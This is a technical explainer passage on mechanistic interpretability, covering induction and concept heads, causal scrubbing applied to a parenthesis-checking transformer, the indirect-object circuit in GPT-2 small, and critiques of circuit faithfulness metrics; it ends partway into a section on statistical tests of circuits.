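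Architectures that differ from the standard transformer can test the individual entries more sharply, because they can change one and leave the others alone. Hybrid language models combine ordinary attention with layers that process text more locally, such as recurrent layers or attention over a short window. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, used them to study how a model retrieves "Oslo" when "Anna" comes up again. They identify the key at the source position as the link between what the local layers prepare and the later retrieval. So the key entry, "the token before this one", is still correct in these models, even though the component that writes it may not be the usual kind of previous-token head.

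The induction head needs a different query in masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. The head works from the masked position, where the embedding is the same for every missing word and so doesn't indicate what to search for. In the sequence A B ... A [mask], the useful query is "the previous token is A", and a layer-0 head has to supply it. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) confirms this in six such models by splitting the attention score according to which component supplies the query and which the key. When the same kind of layer-0 head supplied both, the combination contributed 2.7 to 8.3 logits (units of attention score before the softmax), while every other combination contributed less than 2.4. Because these models also see the text to the right of the mask, some of their induction heads match on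 the *next* token instead.

### Token heads and concept heads

The value entry of the standard specification is a single token. This can't fully explain copying in large models, which also translate words and paraphrase text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found another type of head, the concept induction head, in four models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even when the tokeniser has split it into pieces, whereas the token induction heads described so far copy the next token.

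To tell concept induction heads from token induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained random tokens followed by the word, and then the same random tokens again. They took one head's output at the last random token, just before the word was due to repeat, and patched it into a prompt whose first half was different. Then they supplied "w" and measured whether the patch made "ax" more likely. A head that carries only the next token should not affect the one after it. To score token induction, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the patch's effect on the very next token. The two scores did not correlate, and the top heads in the two rankings hardly overlapped. Some heads also raised the probability of later random tokens, but the largest such effects were at most a third as large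 as those for real words, which suggests that concept heads don't simply carry a list of upcoming tokens.

Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split as "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has combined the three tokens. The separation is imperfect, since head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b ranked third for token copying but still attended noticeably to the ends of words.

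Ablation gave the clearest evidence for two routes. The prompts listed ten words and then began a matching list, which the model had to continue. In one of Feucht and colleagues' examples, the first list is in French and the second in English. Replacing the outputs of the top concept heads with their averages lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not on exact copying. After the same change to the top token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings, but tasks that depend on meaning were largely unaffected. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either route is enough. The pattern held in both Llama models and OLMo-2-7b, but ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

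With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. When asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

An interchange intervention between languages is more informative for a specification. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", and the effect was strongest with 80 heads. This supports the claim that the heads deliver the word's meaning, since an Italian token would have led to Italian output. They did not test the heads' queries and keys this way. Their interventions replace whole outputs, and their evidence on where the heads attend is correlational. The value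 entry for a concept induction head therefore has causal support, but how the head finds the right word remains open.

The output language seems to come from function vector heads, which earlier work had identified as carrying information about which task a prompt calls for. When the same team swapped these heads' outputs between translation prompts, the model kept the word's meaning and changed the language. These heads overlap with the concept-copying heads, though. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score was also the strongest function vector head.

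## A parenthesis checker specified by named variables

The Redwood team's joint test of the induction head used a more general procedure called causal scrubbing. Chan and colleagues developed it in 2022 so that a researcher could write down a hypothesis about a network and have an algorithm work out the substitutions. Redwood Research's online write-up, *Causal Scrubbing*, compares the aim to property-based testing, in which programmers automatically check software against properties it should have. The induction hypothesis mostly listed the routes along which information had to arrive intact. The hypothesis for the team's other test case, a tiny transformer that classifies strings of parentheses, names intermediate variables, so it shows more of the method.

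A string is balanced if every parenthesis can be paired, each opening one with a later closing one. `(())` is balanced and `())(` is not. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, plus MLP layers. Its attention is bidirectional, so each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The input is a start marker at position 0 followed by up to 40 parentheses, and the network's classification is read from the start marker's position. The team tested the network only on randomly generated strings, 26% of them balanced, where it has 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003. They left out harder, adversarial strings because the network does poorly on them, and reliable behavior is easier to explain.

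### The algorithm and its variables

One way to check a string is to scan it from right to left, keeping a running depth that rises by one at each `)` and falls by one at each `(`. The string is balanced if the depth ends at zero and never goes negative. Scanning from the left would work just as well, but this network probably learned to scan from the right because it produces its output at the left end.

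Attention heads compute averages, so the specification replaces the depth with a proportion. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening parentheses from position $i$ to the end of the string. The depth at $i$ is zero when $p_i = 0.5$ and negative when $p_i > 0.5$. The string therefore has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses if $p_1 = 0.5$, and its depth is never negative if $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position.

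The network also seems to check whether the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. The specification combines this check with equal counts into one variable, here called count-and-start. Five strings show how the variables differ:

| String | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | Equal counts | Count-and-start | Never-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0.50, 0.33, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| `()()` | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
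| `())(` | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 1.00 | yes | yes | no |
| `()))` | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | no | no | yes |
| `))((` | 0.50, 0.67, 1.00, 1.00 | yes | no | no |

The specification has to include the check on the first symbol because the network computes it, even though a correct program doesn't need it. If the counts are equal and the string starts with `)`, the rest of the string has one more `(` than `)`, so the depth is already negative at position 2.

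It assigns the variables to components as follows:

| Component | Reads | Computes |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0.0 | All parentheses from its own position to the end | $p_i$ |
| MLPs in layers 0 and 1 | $p_i$ | Whether $p_i \le 0.5$, and count-and-start at position 1 |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 | Position 1 | Count-and-start, copied to position 0 |
| Head 2.1 | All positions | Never-negative, written to position 0 |

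The entry for head 0.0 follows from its weights. In the first layer, an attention score depends only on two tokens and their positions. When the query is an opening parenthesis, the score is the same whether the key is `(` or `)`, and the head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the positions from the query onwards. Write $v_($ and $v_)$ for what the head writes when it attends to each symbol. Its output is then

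$$h_i \approx p_i\, v_( + (1 - p_i)\, v_)$$

The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.995), so the output moves along a single line as $p_i$ changes. If they were also the same length, the output would be $(2p_i - 1)\,v_($, which is zero when the depth is zero.

### The hypothesis as a triple

In causal scrubbing a hypothesis is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$.

$G$ is the network written as a graph of computations. It includes the loss, so each input comes with its correct label. The researcher may rewrite the network into a more convenient form, as long as the new form gives the same result on every input in the dataset. For the parenthesis checker, the team wrote the residual stream at position 0 as a sum of four terms, one for each of the heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and one for everything else.

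The interpretation $I$ is a graph whose nodes are named variables. In the simplest version, count-and-start appears twice, once for each of the two heads, and never-negative appears once. All three feed the verdict "balanced".

The correspondence $c$ assigns each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$, and every arrow in $I$ must have a corresponding arrow in $G$. Any node of $G$ that $c$ leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis. The correspondence doesn't specify which activations represent which values. For example, it links head 2.1 to never-negative without specifying which activation means "yes".

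### The algorithm, step by step

As in path patching, the algorithm gives each route through the network its own copy of the input. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. For each component that feeds the current node and has a named variable, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on that variable.
3. For all other components that feed the current node, draw one input with no restriction.
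4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its component and repeat, until every route reaches the input.
5. Run the network on this mixture and compute the loss against the label from step 1.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs, and it should equal the network's ordinary loss if the hypothesis is right. The team used 2,000 runs per test. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, which makes the method slow for densely connected hypotheses.

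Here are two runs of the simplest version by hand:

| Reference | Head 1.0 | Head 2.0 | Head 2.1 | Everything else | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | `()()` | `())(` | `()))` | `))((` | balanced |
| `())(` | `(())` | `()()` | `))((` | `()))` | unbalanced |

In the first run, the network never processes the reference string, and three of the four strings it does process are unbalanced. It should still output "balanced", because heads 1.0 and 2.0 receive strings that pass count-and-start and head 2.1 receives one that passes never-negative. In the second run, head 2.1 has to signal a failure, so the output should be "unbalanced" even though the other two heads receive balanced strings.

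A more detailed hypothesis might also specify that head 2.0 gets its variable from head 0.0 and from the token at position 1. In the first run, the algorithm would then no longer run head 2.0 on `())(`, but would use that string only to choose others. Head 0.0 might receive `()()`, which matches `())(` on count-and-start, and the token might come from `()))`, which only has to match it on the first symbol. Head 2.0's other inputs come from a random string. The most detailed hypothesis in the project combined up to 51 strings in one run, 42 of them for head 2.1.

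The algorithm makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, so it scrambles any information that the researcher forgot to include.

### Why resample instead of inserting zero or the mean

Redwood Research bases its case for resampling on what it means to call a component unimportant. More plausibly, it means that the component's output carries no information about the current input that the task needs, rather than that the rest of the network ignores the output. If the network did ignore it, replacing it with enormous numbers would do no harm, but in practice this would wreck almost any network. Later components may still depend on the output's usual size and spread. Resampling preserves both and breaks only the connection to the current input, while zero and mean ablation also change the distribution.

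The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives two cases where ablating a component leads to a wrong conclusion. In one, a network predicts a number, and replacing an unimportant component's activation with its average happens to push the predictions upwards. The component will then look useful on data where the network usually guesses too high, and ablating it will appear to improve the network on data where it guesses too low.

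The other case involves dropout, a training method that randomly sets activations to zero. Suppose a network normally relies on components 1 and 2, but has learned to use component 3 when dropout removes component 2. Setting component 2 to zero then switches on component 3, so performance barely falls and the experimenter concludes that component 2 did nothing. Replacing component 2's value with a resampled one doesn't switch on component 3, so performance falls.

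Each resampled activation is realistic on its own, but the combination may be one that no single input produces. This is why the algorithm uses the same random input for all the unimportant components that feed one node. According to the appendix, the network probably needs some of the usual correlations between activations, but the team did not know which.

In 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposed using the constant that minimises the expected loss as the replacement. This avoids the arbitrary choice of zero or the mean, but a constant still removes the variation that Redwood wanted to keep.

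### What each claim recovered

For the baseline, the team shuffled the network's outputs across inputs, which gave a loss of 4.30 and an accuracy of 61%. The hypotheses scored as follows:

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check equal counts, head 2.1 checks never-negative | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with count-and-start instead of equal counts | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
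| Plus the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Plus the direction in which head 0.0 writes $p_1$ | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Count-and-start, plus the inputs to head 2.1 at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All the detailed claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The string `))((` shows why the score rose from 88% to 93%. It has as many opening parentheses as closing ones, so the first hypothesis allows heads 1.0 and 2.0 to run on it when the reference is balanced. But both heads respond to its first symbol and signal "unbalanced". The count-and-start hypothesis forbids this swap, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. The 88% score alone would not have revealed the mistake, because a wrong variable that usually agrees with the right one lowers the score only slightly.

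The third hypothesis traces heads 1.0 and 2.0 back to head 0.0. It recovered 88%, but this is weaker support than it seems, because a control that gave head 0.0 a random string along these routes recovered 84%. Correctly specifying what head 0.0 computes therefore added about four points.

The team tested the direction of head 0.0's output by applying the residual rewrite from the induction experiments, with a prediction based on $p_1$ as the idealised output. The score stayed at 88%, which supports the formula for how the head writes the proportion. This result adds no evidence about whether the head computes the right proportion, since an error there would already have lowered the previous score.

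Some of the missing loss probably comes from a route the hypothesis omits. Under the hypothesis, head 2.0 should signal "balanced" on strings that pass count-and-start but whose depth goes negative somewhere, yet on about half of them it leans towards "unbalanced". Head 2.0 received one such string, `())(`, in the first worked run. The team had initial evidence that head 1.1 detects some negative depths and copies them to position 1, where head 2.0 reads them.

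### Forty chances of a false alarm

The score fell furthest when the team tested the input to head 2.1 one position at a time. For a balanced reference, the head received an activation from a different string at each position. These activations should all pass the test $p_i \le 0.5$. Because the head responds to a failure at any position, one misleading activation among as many as 40 is enough to change the result. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61.

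Misleading activations exist because head 0.0 also pays a little attention to positions before its own. The team described this with an adjusted proportion,

$$p_{\text{adj},i} = b\, p_{\text{before}} + (1 - b)\, p_i$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the share of opening parentheses before position $i$ and $b$ is the attention that falls there. Take position 3 of `((()`. The string from there on is `()`, so $p_3 = 0.5$ and the position passes. But both earlier symbols are opening parentheses, and if $b$ is 0.2, the adjusted proportion is 0.6, which fails. The activation at that position therefore already signals "unbalanced", and the original hypothesis allowed the algorithm to insert it into a balanced string. The adjusted proportion rules this out, and the score rose from 77% to 84%.

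The algorithm is still correct with the adjustment. In a string with equal counts, the shares before and after any point average to 0.5 when weighted by length, so they can't both be above 0.5. The head gives the earlier part less weight than its length alone would give it, so the adjusted proportion exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_i$ does. When the counts are unequal, the two tests can disagree, but the string is already unbalanced.

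Combining all the detailed claims gave 72%. The combined loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses from the two detailed halves, 0.53 and 0.68.

### A constant guess scores 87%

A loss of 1.22 is worse than ignoring the string altogether. A program that always assigns a 26% probability to "balanced" has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

That constant guess scores 87% on the recovered-loss scale. Only the high-level hypotheses and, by a small margin, the claims about heads 1.0 and 2.0 score higher.

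The baseline is lenient because the network is so confident. With shuffled outputs, it is wrong on 39% of strings, and each error has a loss of about 11 units. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends the choice by explaining that the team wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and that someone who knows nothing would hypothesize that inputs and outputs are unrelated. It also warns that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

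The team conceded in the discussion of the results that they should have included the constant guess, but maintained that the explanation still had content. They expected rescaling the scrubbed network's confidence to make it do much better than a constant guess, though they did not report trying it. The accuracies give this some support, since the scrubbed network was right on 82% of strings and always answering "unbalanced" is right on 74%. Tao Lin, who wrote the project's software, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

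A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in the comments on Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but with the scores they had found, he could not tell whether the explanations were mostly right with small omissions or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

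Other readers thought the test was too strict to decide what counts as a real circuit. Shlegeris disagreed in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a study of the method on small artificial graphs. He argued that the algorithm computes a prediction that follows from the hypothesis, so a clear failure counts against the hypothesis, but he was unsure how to interpret middling scores. In a later review, he still called the metric the most reasonable one available and said its low scores had led the group to stop working on interpretability.

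### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can also make a true prediction. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the correct answer is the sum of a list of numbers and the last number is always +1 or −1. The model adds everything up correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number, which allows the algorithm to replace it at random:

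| Last number in the reference | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2 and the hypothesis recovers 100%. This can happen because the model is wrong to begin with, so some substitutions can improve it. The parenthesis checker is nearly perfect, so substitutions can improve it very little.

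As with the average unexplained effect, comparing the losses example by example exposes the problem. In the table, the average change is then 1 instead of 0. The people who devised the example recommend looking at individual losses, and said that Redwood's researchers had started to do so. Another suggestion in the discussion was to compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original's. Redwood objects that such measures require the hypothesis to explain noise as well. A network with random weights, for instance, produces elaborate outputs that mean nothing. One commenter answered that researchers should want to know about a mechanism with no average effect on one dataset, because it may matter a great deal on another.

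One hypothesis about the parenthesis checker also received a misleadingly high score. The team made the hypothesis about head 2.1 more specific by splitting its input at each position into several terms and drawing each from a different string. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and should score lower, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. The team did not accept this improvement as genuine. When all the terms came from one string, a stray signal of "unbalanced" arrived at full strength, and mixing terms from several strings diluted it.

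They proposed letting an adversary choose among the swaps that a hypothesis permits. Here the adversary would choose to draw the terms together, and the score would return to 77%. In reply to the artificial examples, Shlegeris also suggested testing a hypothesis with the permitted swaps that make it look worst. The researchers who constructed those examples agreed that this would catch them, but expected a worst-case score to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

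### Same groups, same function

Causal scrubbing checks only whether inputs that share a value of the named variable are interchangeable at a given activation, not what that activation means. Two variables that divide the dataset into the same groups therefore lead to the same substitutions and scores. The interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues use in causal abstraction can be more demanding, because they also compare the network's changed output with the output the interpretation predicts.

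Grouping inputs by exact values also causes practical problems. If a variable is continuous, the algorithm won't swap two inputs whose values are close but not equal. If a variable is very detailed, the dataset may contain no second input with the same value, and Redwood Research notes that the hypothesis then can't be tested.

A hypothesis can also score well because it has too few nodes. Suppose the interpretation of the parenthesis checker has a single variable, "balanced", which corresponds to the output of the whole network. The algorithm then swaps outputs only between strings with the same label. This recovers 100%, although the hypothesis doesn't specify how the network checks the parentheses. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a similar example with sorting. If one node stands for "sorts the list", the test can't distinguish quicksort from mergesort, because both turn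 the same inputs into the same outputs.

A reply to that study points out that the limit applies to each node separately. If the researcher splits quicksort into several nodes with their own intermediate results, but the network uses mergesort, the substitutions will disrupt it. The study's results show that the test can detect wrong intermediate steps. The study tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses about a graph built to add four digits in a fixed order. Exchanging the two digits of the first addition made no difference, as expected, and the loss grew with the number of incorrect additions in the hypothesis.

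## The circuit that names the indirect object in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, compared with six in the parenthesis checker, and it learned to predict ordinary text rather than do one task. A specification for it must therefore first pick out the heads that matter for one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to do this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

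Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). Wang and colleagues label the two occurrences of "John" S1 and S2, and the final word END. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the IO name minus its score for the S name, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the IO name the higher score on 99.3% of prompts.

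A simple algorithm gives the same answers: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Heads, and where they act | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11), at the word after S1 | Own position | The position one place back | The token "John" | "The previous token is John" |
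| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0), at S2 | The token "John" | The token "John" at S1 | The position of S1 | Where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9), at S2 | The token "John" | "The previous token is John" | Not traced | Where the earlier "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10), at END | No significant input from earlier heads | What earlier heads wrote at S2 | What earlier heads wrote at S2 | A token signal and a position signal |
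| Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0), at END | The two signals | The names | The name | Higher logit for the name it attends to |
| Negative name-mover heads (10.7, 11.10), at END | As for name movers | The names | The name | Lower logit for the name it attends to |
| Backup name-mover heads (eight, in layers 9 to 11), at END | Mostly as for name movers | The names | The name | Little, until the name movers are gone |

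Some entries rest on better evidence than others. Interventions support the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys, but the entries for the duplicate-token heads come mostly from attention patterns. Wang and colleagues list further checks they skipped for lack of time, such as testing whether the OV circuits of these heads copy position information.

### Working backwards from the answer

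Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, starting from the model's output. They paired each prompt with an "ABC prompt", which has the same template but three unrelated names. Because no name is repeated, nothing in the ABC prompt indicates which name should come last. For each head, they substituted its output on the ABC prompt only along the paths to the model's output at END that don't pass through other heads. These include paths through MLP layers.

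Replacing the signals from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the IO name. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

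Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they have the opposite effect, lowering the logit of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong by making its predictions less confident. A later account describes it as copy suppression.

The name movers attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and the explanation could lie in their values, keys or queries. Their values copy names. Their keys at "Mary" can't contain information about later words, because each position can draw only on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the queries at END, but they did not report patching the keys to support this argument.

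Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". So in the intact model these heads keep that attention away from the subject, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

The S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. Their output also depends on the position of S1, though they hardly attend to S1. An earlier head must have written that information at S2, where the S-inhibition heads read it through their values (V-composition). Path patching into those values found four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the word after S1.

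An induction head would produce that second pattern, and the induction specification predicts where its keys come from. Path patching into the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 at the word after S1 identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token. Patching into the queries of 5.5 and 6.9 showed nothing significant. On repeated sequences of random tokens, 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern.

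In the example sentence, though, an ordinary induction head at the second "John" would raise the probability of "went", which does not help predict the indirect object. The circuit instead uses the head's output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the head writes that pointer, so the value entry for these heads is still missing.

Patching the queries, keys and values separately also matters for the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect when they path patched into the queries. When they patched into the keys instead of the values, they found three additional heads with less tidy attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affected the keys, but in the opposite direction from their effect on the values, so replacing the whole output of either head would have mixed the two effects.

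### A token signal and a position signal

The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself (avoid "John", wherever it is) or its location (avoid the second name, whatever it is). Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. On ordinary prompts the two always point to the same word, so the experimenters needed prompts that separate them.

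They took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from a second prompt, inserted them into the run on the original prompt, and let the rest of the model recompute. The names in this table are illustrative, and the original prompt is always "Mary and John ... John":

| Second prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... John | John | Second name | 3.55 |
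| Anna and Tom ... Tom | Unrelated | Second name | 2.45 |
| John and Mary ... Mary | Mary | Second name | 1.77 |
| John and Mary ... John | John | First name | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna ... Tom | Unrelated | First name | −1.96 |
| Mary and John ... Mary | Mary | First name | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model now prefers "John". In the fourth row the token signal is still correct, but the reversed position signal outweighs it. The six results fit a simple sum fairly well:

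$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reversed one. The average error is 7% of the baseline logit difference.

These are interchange interventions, and they are the paper's best evidence for named variables. Path patching had shown only that the name movers' queries depend on the S-inhibition heads. Here the answer moves in the direction the specification predicts for each combination.

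The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs from prompts with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from prompts with a different name in the same place had an effect of under 8%, so these earlier heads contribute almost nothing to the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may read that signal from S2, where the token is "John", but Wang and colleagues did not trace it.

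The exact meaning of "position" is also unclear. Wang and colleagues also patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings, where both occurrences of the subject come later but stay the same distance apart. The logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before. So the signal probably encodes relative position (how many places back the same name appeared) rather than absolute position.

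All of these swaps replace the heads' entire outputs. They show that the outputs carry both signals, but not that each signal occupies its own part of the activation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on fixed tasks. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding such parts. A method receives a named variable and must identify which features of an activation carry it. For the indirect-object task, the baseline methods search the heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small.

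The evaluation is an interchange intervention on the chosen features. On most tasks, the score is the share of swaps after which the network and the specification give the same answer. For the indirect object task, it is the squared error between the logit the specification predicts and the logit the network produces. This comparison is stricter because a swap can change the logit difference by the wrong amount and still leave the same name with the highest logit.

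Distributed alignment search, which uses the specification's predictions to learn directions in the activation, gave the best results across the benchmark. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned without those predictions, did no better than the activation's original dimensions. Using the predictions to learn directions risks the subspace patching illusion, in which a swap succeeds by activating a normally unused pathway.

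### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over ABC prompts from the same template. An average over the normal prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the test needs to remove. They left all the MLP layers intact.

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. The three tests are:

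- **Faithfulness.** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's 3.56.
- **Completeness.** For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. Circuit and model should suffer equally when they lose the same heads.
- **Minimality.** For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Removing $v$ should make a difference in at least one setting.

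Faithfulness was easy to satisfy. A smaller circuit, with half the heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, even though it left out the negative and backup name movers and the less clear-cut early heads. If faithfulness were the only criterion, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation.

The smaller circuit is not complete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than they expected, because other heads took over. The smaller circuit lacks those heads, so the same removal lowers its logit difference far more. Wang and colleagues added the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the removal, calling them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two follow the subject in different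 ways. Head 10.7 also switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Dropout during training may have caused this compensation, but that is a guess.

The 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class. They then built up the removed set $K$ one head at a time, trying to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The sets they found mix classes (one contains 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), which makes it hard to tell what is missing from the circuit. The smaller circuit did about equally badly under this search.

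Every head passed the minimality test, with effects from about 37% of the model's logit difference for head 0.1 down to about 1% for heads 9.0 and 11.9. However, the test is easy to pass, because the experimenters may pick whichever $K$ makes a head look important, and the test uses the absolute value of the effect, so a head can pass by lowering the logit difference as well as by raising it. Name mover 9.6 passes even though removing it after the other two name movers *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

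The circuit did lead to a successful prediction about behaviour. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink made the model rank the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

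The MLP layers are a larger omission. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together brought the logit difference to −1.1. The 87% figure therefore measures the 26 heads plus every MLP layer in the model.

### What moves the 87%

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reran the faithfulness test with other reasonable settings. The original test removed whole heads, although Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections between heads. Removing connections instead gave much higher scores. When the test used both connections and the specified token positions, the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

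A score above 100% means that the circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, so the circuit is missing something that weakens this preference in the model.

Other choices lower the score. When whole heads were ablated, using activations resampled from individual ABC prompts gave lower scores than using averages. Ablating at every token position instead of only the specified ones also lowered the score. The score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average, and Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. Some combinations of settings gave scores below 0%.

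The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real data.

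The circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual prompts. Scores for individual prompts vary widely around either average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

These results make "87% faithful" hard to interpret unless the full measurement method is given, but they don't refute the head classes, which rest on separate experiments. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that part of the method determines which task the circuit is tested on. Replacing activations with their averages over ABC prompts keeps the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model picks the name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit that passes must also include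 the components that make the model produce a name at all.

Mueller and colleagues try to remove one arbitrary choice, the size of the circuit. They have each search method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measure the area between the curve of faithfulness scores and the ideal value of 1, so zero is best. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75. Edge attribution patching, a fast approximate way to rank connections, scored 0.03 when it used activations from a paired prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations. The benchmark also evaluates circuits with paired prompts, so it favours methods that search the same way. The ranking of methods also varies between models. Patching every connection exactly was the best method in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

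### Statistical tests

Is 87% close enough? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced that judgement with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
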